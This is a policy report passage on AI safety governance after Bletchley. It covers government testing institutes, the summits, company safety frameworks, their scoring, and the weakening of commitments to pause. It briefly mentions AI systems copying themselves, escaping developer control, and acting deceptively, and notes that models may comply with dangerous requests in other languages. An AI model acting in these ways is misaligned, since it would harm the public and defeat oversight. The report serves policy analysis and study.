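Under these voluntary arrangements, a developer has no legal duty to change a model because of a government test. An institute can send the developer its findings, warn ministers or publish, but it cannot delay a release. British MPs stressed in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The ten gaps they identified in British policy include the lack of powers to obtain models and to restrict or halt deployment. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body they examined had no power to act on its findings, and that outside the EU none of their 20 jurisdictions imposed a binding evaluation duty on model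 developers.

The case for the voluntary approach is reasonable. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, and a company may be more willing to give an unfiltered model to a partner than to a regulator. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but warns that the institute's access depends on the companies' goodwill and has been under threat. Models with openly published weights pose a different problem, because anyone can test them after release but nobody can recall them.

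In its reply to the 2024 committee, the government agreed to put the institute on a statutory footing and to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Neither had become law by November 2026. In October 2026, ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), who criticises the clause in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause, government access to models will no longer depend on companies' goodwill alone, although Britain might struggle to enforce it against a foreign company.

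### The shared evidence

The aim of shared evidence is much easier to trace to a later result. Bengio and colleagues cite a mandate from the Bletchley summit for the *International AI Safety Report*. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report, and the UK institute helps to run its secretariat. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations advised on it. The published list of nominating bodies includes China but not the United States.

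Governments recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness and privacy in the Bletchley Declaration, and the 2025 International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition is narrower. It concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations scientific panel. This makes it more useful to officials who work on weapons or cyberattacks and less useful to those who work on discrimination.

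Its effect on policy is hard to trace because it makes no policy recommendations and leaves governments to draw their own conclusions. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister responsible for information technology, wrote in a foreword that it was intended to help shape national strategies, but that doesn't show that governments have used it. Researchers do use it, as Schwab and colleagues did when describing the risks of general-purpose models. People may have carried its ideas into law more effectively than the text did. Bengio and Marietje Schaake, one of its senior advisers, both chaired groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is a plausible but unproven route of influence.

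### New names and new tasks

None of the bodies in the table now has "safety" in its name.

| Body | First name | Later names | Present emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime and loss of control |
| American institute | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (2026) | National security risks, rival countries' models and American competitiveness |
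| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Common testing methods |

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the British name change at the Munich Security Conference. Kyle (2025) told a committee chair that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), he told MPs that the team had always had these priorities, that its work did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias, and that other parts of his department would deal with bias.

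The British institute's work changed less than its new name suggests. It gained a team on criminal misuse, but it continued to test models and study loss of control. The change did make clear that the institute was not responsible for fairness, one of the concerns in the Declaration.

The American institute changed more. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the first renaming as a break with censorship and regulation that he said had used national security as a pretext. He kept the voluntary testing but told the centre to focus on demonstrable national security risks, assess foreign rivals' systems and resist what he considered burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. The second renaming follows President Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence".

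The centre's capacity has also suffered. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political pressure could alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others think closeness to the president might bring it more attention and money.

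The international network has dropped "safety" from its name, which now describes only its members' work. This probably makes membership easier for governments that have dropped the word at home. Britain coordinates the network, according to Westminster Brief, and members have run joint tests of AI agents. In one exercise, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The United States was not among the nine participants.

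### Paris and New Delhi

The summits moved away from severe risks. At Seoul in 2024, governments and companies had expected the next meeting to define international risk thresholds that would require mitigation, but Paris "went the other way", as TVC News put it. The Paris statement of February 2025 was about inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain and the United States both declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Britain objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not properly address national security, while Vice-President JD Vance warned that too much regulation would hold the industry back, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*.

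At the next summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, companies pledged to publish data on how people use their systems and to improve evaluation in more languages. Both pledges now appear in the Hiroshima questionnaire. Anyone can check whether a company has published usage data, but it is harder to check whether evaluation in Hindi or Swahili has improved, because that requires an agreed starting point.

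Supporters see the new agenda as a correction. eTrade for all, a United Nations-led partnership on digital trade, published an article describing the shift at Paris from speculative long-term risks to immediate ones as "a leap forward". Schwab and colleagues cite research by Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji on how international AI governance neglects the priorities of poorer regions. Vaishnaw argued in his foreword that safety for India and the global South depends on inclusion, capable institutions and fair access to computing power and data. Testing in more languages is also a safety measure in the Bletchley sense, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language.

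Critics think the summits abandoned AI safety, the subject that most needed governments to act together. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes waning political momentum at Paris and suggests that Britain's refusal to sign could be read as a defence of the Bletchley legacy. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, another contributor doubts that the summits can still play their original role and proposes focusing more narrowly on security risks.

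Neither New Delhi pledge obliges a company to show a government its model or to set a limit on dangerous capabilities, as critics have pointed out. But widening the agenda did not require dropping the earlier one. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told MPs on his return from India that adoption and safety too often appear as a trade-off, according to UK Parliament.

### The return of frontier risk in autumn 2026

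In May, the G7 digital ministers promised to start discussions that would include members of the international network. After a summer of incidents with AI agents, they met online on 20 October, and France, as chair, issued a statement on the security of frontier models. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the statement.

The statement covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before release, and saw a need to coordinate how information about risks and incidents is shared. They wanted to use existing work by the network, standards bodies, the OECD and the Hiroshima reporting framework, in voluntary cooperation with developers. They also considered a high-level group to connect the G7's channels on digital policy,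 cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs, but did not decide to create one.

These risks are largely the same as those in the Bletchley Declaration, but the ministers named the Hiroshima process and their own May declaration as their foundations, so this report grades the link to Bletchley as "resembling." Like the Bletchley Declaration, the statement does not require companies to submit models or set a response to any test result.

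On 9 November six governments and ten companies went somewhat further in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The first signatories included Canada, France, the Netherlands, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Britain or the United States. They agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. If they follow through, outsiders could regularly compare test results across models for the first time. The declaration's main commitments on evaluation set no deadline.

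The only power the British institute clearly has is to warn ministers, and it has used it. In a letter of 29 November, it reported that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which was accelerating development. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, read part of the letter to MPs, and Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham wants the G20 to reach an agreement on AI in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency, and the Commons committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention.

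## The Seoul commitments as company safety frameworks

A government institute can test a model, but the developer decides how the results affect its release. In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to make those decisions in advance and publish them in a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one, counting a draft from xAI. The other eight apparently still have not.

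### What the frameworks contain

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (updated December 2025), by the evaluator METR, compares the twelve documents and identifies nine common elements. The table pairs each element with the nearest Seoul commitment.

| Seoul commitment | Element in the frameworks | Frameworks with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | When and how often the company tests | 9 |
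| I. Assess risks | Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |
| II. Set thresholds | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| III. Explain safeguards | Security for model weights | 11 |
| III. Explain safeguards | Limits on what users can get from the released model | 12 |
| IV. Say what happens at a threshold | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| IV. Say what happens at a threshold | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
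| VI. Assign responsibility | Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Introduction, on later changes | A plan for updating the framework | 12 |

Thresholds are the most distinctive part of the Seoul text, yet Cohere, Naver and Nvidia published frameworks without capability thresholds.

The companies mostly chose the same risks. Eleven of the twelve cover biological or chemical weapons, ten cover cyberattacks, and six cover AI that automates AI research. Only Google DeepMind and Nvidia list large-scale manipulation as a separate risk. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells mainly to businesses, concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination. It leaves out models that act or copy themselves autonomously, arguing that research on the likelihood of such harm is still too immature.

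The Seoul commitments let companies define their thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk or by other factors. Most chose capabilities. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, explains this choice as a compromise. The computing power used in training is easy to count but is a poor indicator of danger. People ultimately care about the probability of a disaster, but nobody can measure it well. Capabilities indicate danger better than computing power does and are easier to measure than probability. The forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) concedes that capability thresholds alone may miss how people would use a system after release. Meta instead starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to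 people with little skill, and asks whether its model would uniquely enable one.

### A worked example from OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes at length, shows how the parts fit together. For biological and chemical weapons the steps are:

1. OpenAI names the risk. This is one of three categories it tracks, alongside cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Staff describe how severe harm could come about, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the description.
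2. It sets thresholds. A model is "High" if it gives meaningful help to a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering process without people when connected to laboratory equipment.
3. It tests the model. Testers try to bring out its full abilities and compare the results with the thresholds. OpenAI reported that versions of its deep research model without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.
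4. It applies safeguards. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must have security controls in place while it develops the model. At Critical, safeguards are necessary during development even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model.
5. It decides and publishes. The advisory group assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation. For major deployments, OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests, the results in each category and its reasons for releasing the model, with redactions where necessary.

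An outsider can check whether OpenAI published test results for a major model, but checking whether OpenAI classified the model correctly is much harder, because "meaningful" help has no numerical threshold and OpenAI itself judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. The baseline is more exact. OpenAI measures help against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. If it compared each model with the best tools available at the time, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model seeming to add much.

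Other companies drew the line for weapons in similar but not identical places.

| Company and level | Who gets help | Help with what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | People with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (2025 version) | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining weapons, and using them | Not stated in the definition |
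| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Causing additional expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
| Microsoft, High | Experts, or people with moderate skills | A new threat for experts, a known one for the others | Not stated in the definition |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold and stay below another's with identical test results.

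The companies also differ on who makes the final decision. At Microsoft, the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates decide, and they approve a release only if safeguards have brought the risk down to low or medium. Naver, a South Korean internet company, gives the decision to its board or the board's risk committee, while Cohere's chief executive has delegated it to the chief scientist. Meta refers only to "a leadership team".

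### Frameworks older than the Seoul summit

METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first that September, eight months before the Seoul summit. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its framework in the week before the summit. The Seoul commitments therefore partly generalised what three of the 16 original signatories were already doing. For those three, the company documents influenced the international text more than the text influenced them.

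Nine more companies published frameworks between the summit and March 2025, several just before the deadline, which is fairly good evidence that the Seoul commitments influenced them. The link counts as acknowledged because the companies had promised in the Seoul text to write these documents. No law yet required a framework, though companies could see that EU rules were coming. Some of the nine might have written one anyway as their models improved, but they are unlikely to have chosen the same few weeks without a shared deadline.

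### Who published

ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025 in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. The table shows the latest known position of each of the 20 signatories.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published by the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Draft in February 2025, final version in August | xAI |
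| Published by March 2025, probably just after the deadline | Nvidia |
| Related document, but no framework for severe risks from frontier models | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The last two rows are based on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from December 2025. IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. More recent information exists for only two of the missing companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework on 3 June 2026. A small company that has stopped building frontier models may have less need of a framework, but the Seoul text does not exempt it.

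The commitments required more than publishing a document. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project, an American watchdog, found that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of them. In its press release, which appears in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the group did credit OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and deceptive models.

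### The Chinese signatories and the parallel pledge

None of the three Chinese signatories is known to have published a framework. Zhipu had nearly nine months to write one, but MiniMax and 01.AI signed three days before the deadline.

In December 2024, however, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a domestic pledge organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess safety before release, test models throughout their life cycle (including by red teaming), and set up ways to manage vulnerabilities.

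Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found "sometimes identical language" in the Chinese and Seoul texts and argued that one had directly inspired the other. He also noted that China often presents foreign ideas as domestic ones to give them more legitimacy at home. His argument is plausible, but it rests on similarity, so the link counts as a resemblance.

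The Chinese companies promised more than the Seoul signatories on data security, critical infrastructure and open-source models. But their pledge left out the core of the Seoul text, which is thresholds for severe risk and a plan for what to do if a model crosses one. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to signal support for AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the alliance's pledge gained five new companies and a promise to strengthen the assessment of misuse "in frontier fields". That month the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework that does have thresholds. Crossing a "yellow line" calls for more protection and oversight, and crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on further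 development or release. They offered the framework to developers as an example to adopt.

Chinese models still undergo testing despite the lack of published frameworks. Under rules from 2023, providers of public chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release, a duty that American companies did not have. Zhang and colleagues point out that these checks mainly concern content and security, not catastrophic risks. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results.

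### How SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, produced the most detailed assessment of the documents. Its researchers wrote 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them into four equally weighted areas. They scored each framework on every criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%. One researcher scored three areas and another scored the fourth, and two more checked the results. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

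Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and the Emirati company G42 with 24%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Amazon and Microsoft 18% each, Nvidia and xAI 16% each, Magic 11% and Naver 10%. Cohere came last with 8%, partly because it had chosen different risks. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which may have helped it fit the criteria better.

| Area | Median score | Score if one company matched the best on every criterion |
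|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column shows a hypothetical framework that combines the best score any company earned on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, so a company could greatly improve its framework by copying its competitors. The biggest gap is in governance, where good practice exists but few companies follow it. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined score only 39%, so copying would help much less.

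The absolute scores are harder to interpret. The researchers deliberately chose a standard that no AI company yet meets, and they do not claim that a score of 34% means a company manages a third of its risks. Critics of the companies could also have made a fairer comparison, such as with how aviation companies documented their risks when their industry was a few years old.

SaferAI scored companies' written policies rather than their conduct, so a score could make a company look more or less careful than it was. SaferAI also didn't judge whether the processes were any good. A company could earn credit for a threshold that it had set too high to catch a dangerous model in time. The scores also go out of date quickly. The assessment covers the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic has since published several new versions, beginning with a major revision in February 2026.

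xAI illustrates the difference between text and conduct. According to SaferAI, it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The model's scores on hacking tests exceeded specific thresholds in xAI's February draft. The final version, published the following month, no longer contained those thresholds.

### Evidence on what companies did

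The first systematic study of whether AI companies keep their voluntary commitments, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), examined the pledges that 16 companies made to the US government, most of them in 2023. It is relevant to the Seoul commitments because their introduction lists eight "current best practices" that match the eight White House commitments one for one, in the same order.

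The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The worst result was on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

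A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. The companies had promised public reports on only one of the eight subjects, and they have good reason not to describe their defences against theft in detail. Wang and colleagues accept this but argue that companies could disclose more without weakening their security. The scores are best read as a measure of how much an outsider can confirm, and they cannot show whether a company changed anything because of its pledge.

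Cohere, Meta and Nvidia each scored zero on weight security in that study, and a few months later all three had frameworks with a section on it. The Seoul deadline may have led them to improve their security, or only to describe the security they already had.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, published a broader index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. No company got more than a C+ overall. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On safety frameworks alone, Anthropic earned a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

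The reviewers reported that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship model they assessed. Anthropic had run them on an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In such a trial, some participants attempt part of a dangerous task with the model's help and others without it, and researchers compare the results. Several companies define their weapons thresholds by how much a model helps people, and these trials are the most direct way to measure that. Without them, a company has to estimate it from benchmarks and expert judgement.

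The reviewers also found that OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, that OpenAI completed some external testing only after a period of broad internal use, and that xAI had not specified who makes decisions about risk. They criticised several companies for weakening their promises to pause development.

The index also has weaknesses. Reviewers weighted the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute could not verify what companies told it. One indicator records whether a company's staff signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which reflects their policy views rather than the company's safety practices. The grades for safety frameworks are also not independent of SaferAI's scores, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence.

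In the institute's survey, Anthropic and Meta reported that they had substantially implemented their frameworks, meaning that most of the policies and safeguards in them were operating. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the three companies that had frameworks before Seoul, described implementation as still in progress more than a year after the deadline. A framework's publication date is therefore a poor guide to when the company puts it fully into practice.

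### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known dispute over conduct concerns Google. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public as an "experimental" version, and it published a model card about three weeks later. Critics said the card had too little detail to show how Google had tested for dangerous capabilities. Google said it had already tested the model for safety and had intended to publish a card when the model became generally available.

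In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that the model had undergone rigorous checks, including by the British institute and other outside testers.

Google can reasonably argue that it kept the Seoul commitments, read strictly. The signatories promised to be transparent about how they carry out the commitments, but AGORA's copy of the text sets no deadline for documents on individual models, and Google had published its framework well before February 2025. Still, for about three weeks people outside the company could use its strongest model without any published evidence that Google had applied the framework to it. If a developer can postpone that evidence by calling a public release experimental, transparency before release becomes optional. The Hiroshima code is clearer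 because it calls for a report on every significant new release.

### What the frameworks leave out

A capability threshold determines when a company adds safeguards, but not how much harm the company is prepared to risk. A measurable risk tolerance might be, using invented figures, a chance of no more than one in 100,000 a year that a model contributes to an attack killing over 1,000 people. A company with such a limit would have to show its estimates, and outsiders could dispute either the estimates or the limit. SaferAI found that no company published probability or severity scores for the scenarios it worries about.

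The companies' reason is that nobody can yet calculate such probabilities reliably, and an invented number could give false confidence. That is a fair objection to relying on the number alone, but a weaker one to publishing a rough range with the reasoning behind it, since a company that decides to release a model has already accepted some level of risk. The Seoul text allowed either approach, but it also required companies to set thresholds for when severe risk becomes "intolerable" and to explain how they chose them.

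The frameworks include almost no processes for discovering unknown risks. The signatories agreed to red-team models for "severe and novel threats", yet all twelve frameworks scored between 0% and 10% on finding new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 indicate that red teaming may reveal some, and Nvidia mentions testing for "emerging risks", but none of the three describes a search for risks outside its existing list. A company can therefore follow its framework exactly and still miss a risk that nobody thought of when writing it.

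The frameworks also provide for weaker outside scrutiny than the Seoul commitments. The signatories agreed that trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, should have input into the thresholds. For risk assessments, they agreed only to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all". OpenAI's framework provides for independent evaluation before a release if OpenAI itself decides that the release warrants it and a suitable evaluator is available.

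## The Seoul promise to halt development or deployment

Under the fourth Seoul commitment, a company will continue developing or deploying a model only if it assesses that the remaining risk will stay below its thresholds. If no mitigation can keep the risk below them, the company will not develop or deploy the model at all. The commitment makes no exception for a company whose competitors continue.

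Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each put a version of this promise into a safety framework, and each has since rewritten it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added wording that makes at least part of their restraint depend on what competitors do.

### What the clause leaves to the company

Each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this trigger into a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation, because it had concluded that models at that level did not need the stricter safeguards. Anthropic may have been right, but anyone who had relied on the 2023 threshold had to trust the company's judgment that it was no longer needed.

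The company also decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its policy's version history that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

The company also judges whether its mitigations are adequate. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third level of safeguards, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic called the revision minor. Eight days later it applied that level to a model for the first time. A company that can redefine an adequate safeguard shortly before it needs one is unlikely ever to conclude that mitigations "cannot" work.

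The signatories did not define "develop" either. It could mean starting a training run, continuing one, or adapting a finished model. "Deploy" could mean a public release or use by the company's own staff, and a company that lets a model do its research may run serious risks without releasing anything. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, only a "Critical" model needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development as well as before release.

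### Four versions and their revisions

| Company | Early wording | Later wording | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training of more powerful models if safety procedures cannot keep up. October 2024: do not train or deploy without adequate safeguards | February 2026: delay highly capable models in two scenarios, both defined by what rivals do | An unconditional promise became conditional |
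| OpenAI | December 2023: deploy only models rated "medium" or lower after mitigation, and develop further only those rated "high" or lower | April 2025: safeguards before deployment at High, and during development at Critical | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put deployment or development on hold, or add other protocols, if a model reaches a threshold before mitigations are ready | February 2025: the response may include a hold | "Would" became "may", and adoption may depend on other developers |
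| Meta | February 2025: stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | April 2026: in that case, apply the measures listed in a table | The main sentence no longer mentions stopping, but the threshold covers more models |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came closest to a mechanical rule, because a rating decided what OpenAI could do next. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, kept the restriction on deployment and added the clause about rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the line "we may adjust our requirements". Under the clause, OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than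 the rival's. An outsider could check the public acknowledgement, but the other conditions depend on OpenAI's judgement.

Under Google DeepMind's revised clause, quoted by METR, a plan for dealing with a risky model "may involve" putting deployment or further development on hold. The 2024 version also allowed the company to add protocols instead of pausing. In the 2025 version, Google DeepMind also explained that some mitigations have much less social value if only one developer adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

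In version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta wrote that "we will stop development" if it could not mitigate a critical risk. In the successor it announced on 8 April 2026, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the same sentence refers readers to a table of measures. This wording is less definite but not necessarily weaker, because the measures can still include a halt. Meta also changed its test for a dangerous model. Before, the model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and now it need only "substantially contribute" to one. This makes it harder for Meta to argue that a model is acceptable because a competitor's model gives the same help.

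### Anthropic's version 3

Anthropic made the largest change. PC Gamer quotes the company's original statement that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also describes the earlier policy as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

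On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with two lists in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The first covers what the company will do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as the existing ones. The second covers what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do, such as making a strong argument that not even a state-backed team could use a highly capable model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

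The strictest terms in an appendix on competitors concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

| Scenario | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
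| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | Delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
| One competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix does not require a delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is the most likely scenario if Anthropic is right about the industry. The standards of proof narrow the requirement further, because a company that is unsure about its rivals has neither clear nor strong evidence about them. Anthropic acknowledged that it would often lack the information to tell which scenario applied.

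Anthropic replaced the old promise with duties to explain itself. It must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it believes industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with other companies, it must describe the competition, the benefits of continuing and what it has done to seek regulation. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the report. These duties are much easier to check than the old promise, but Anthropic can satisfy all of them and still release a model it considers dangerous.

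In April, version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, which any company can do without a policy.

The conditional clauses are hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which makes no allowance for competition. A company could argue that rivals' conduct is one of the "other factors" it may consider when setting thresholds, and signatories may change their approach if they explain why, as Anthropic did. But on that reading, a threshold for "intolerable" risk can rise whenever another developer behaves badly.

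### Whether a company should stop alone

Anthropic bases its case for the revision on the combined risk from all developers. It argues that if one developer pauses while others train models with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. One executive told TIME that the question was whether to make unilateral commitments when competitors are "blazing ahead". Semafor reported that a board member described the old policy as tying the company to the mast. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow development without regulation.

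The case depends on how much a careful company lowers the risk from its rivals by continuing to develop models. Suppose, with invented figures, that the other developers' models carry a 2% chance of a catastrophe in a given year and that the careful company's model adds half a percentage point. Stopping leaves the world worse off only if losing the company's research and influence raises the others' risk by more than that half point. Defenders of the revision therefore assume that at least one capable rival would continue, that few or none would follow the pause, and that the careful company's influence is large compared with the danger from its own models. In February 2026 this was a forecast, and Anthropic wrote that a lone pause with careless rivals "has not yet arisen".

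The argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. If a rival already offers a model that helps people make weapons, a second company prevents little by withholding a similar one. But a model that might escape its developer's control adds a separate risk, even if a competitor already has a dangerous model.

Critics object that competition is the main reason a company would be tempted to break its promise, so a clause that lapses under competitive pressure protects people only when they need it least. "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Mowshowitz asks in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer believe any laboratory's safety promises.

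One company's conditional clause can also trigger another's. If a single developer released a high-risk model without safeguards, OpenAI could have grounds to adjust its requirements. The release could also free Anthropic from having to delay in the second scenario, which applies only if *all* the relevant competitors are careful. Each company would have followed its own framework, but industry standards would have fallen towards those of the least careful developer. Anthropic feared that pausing alone would have the same result.

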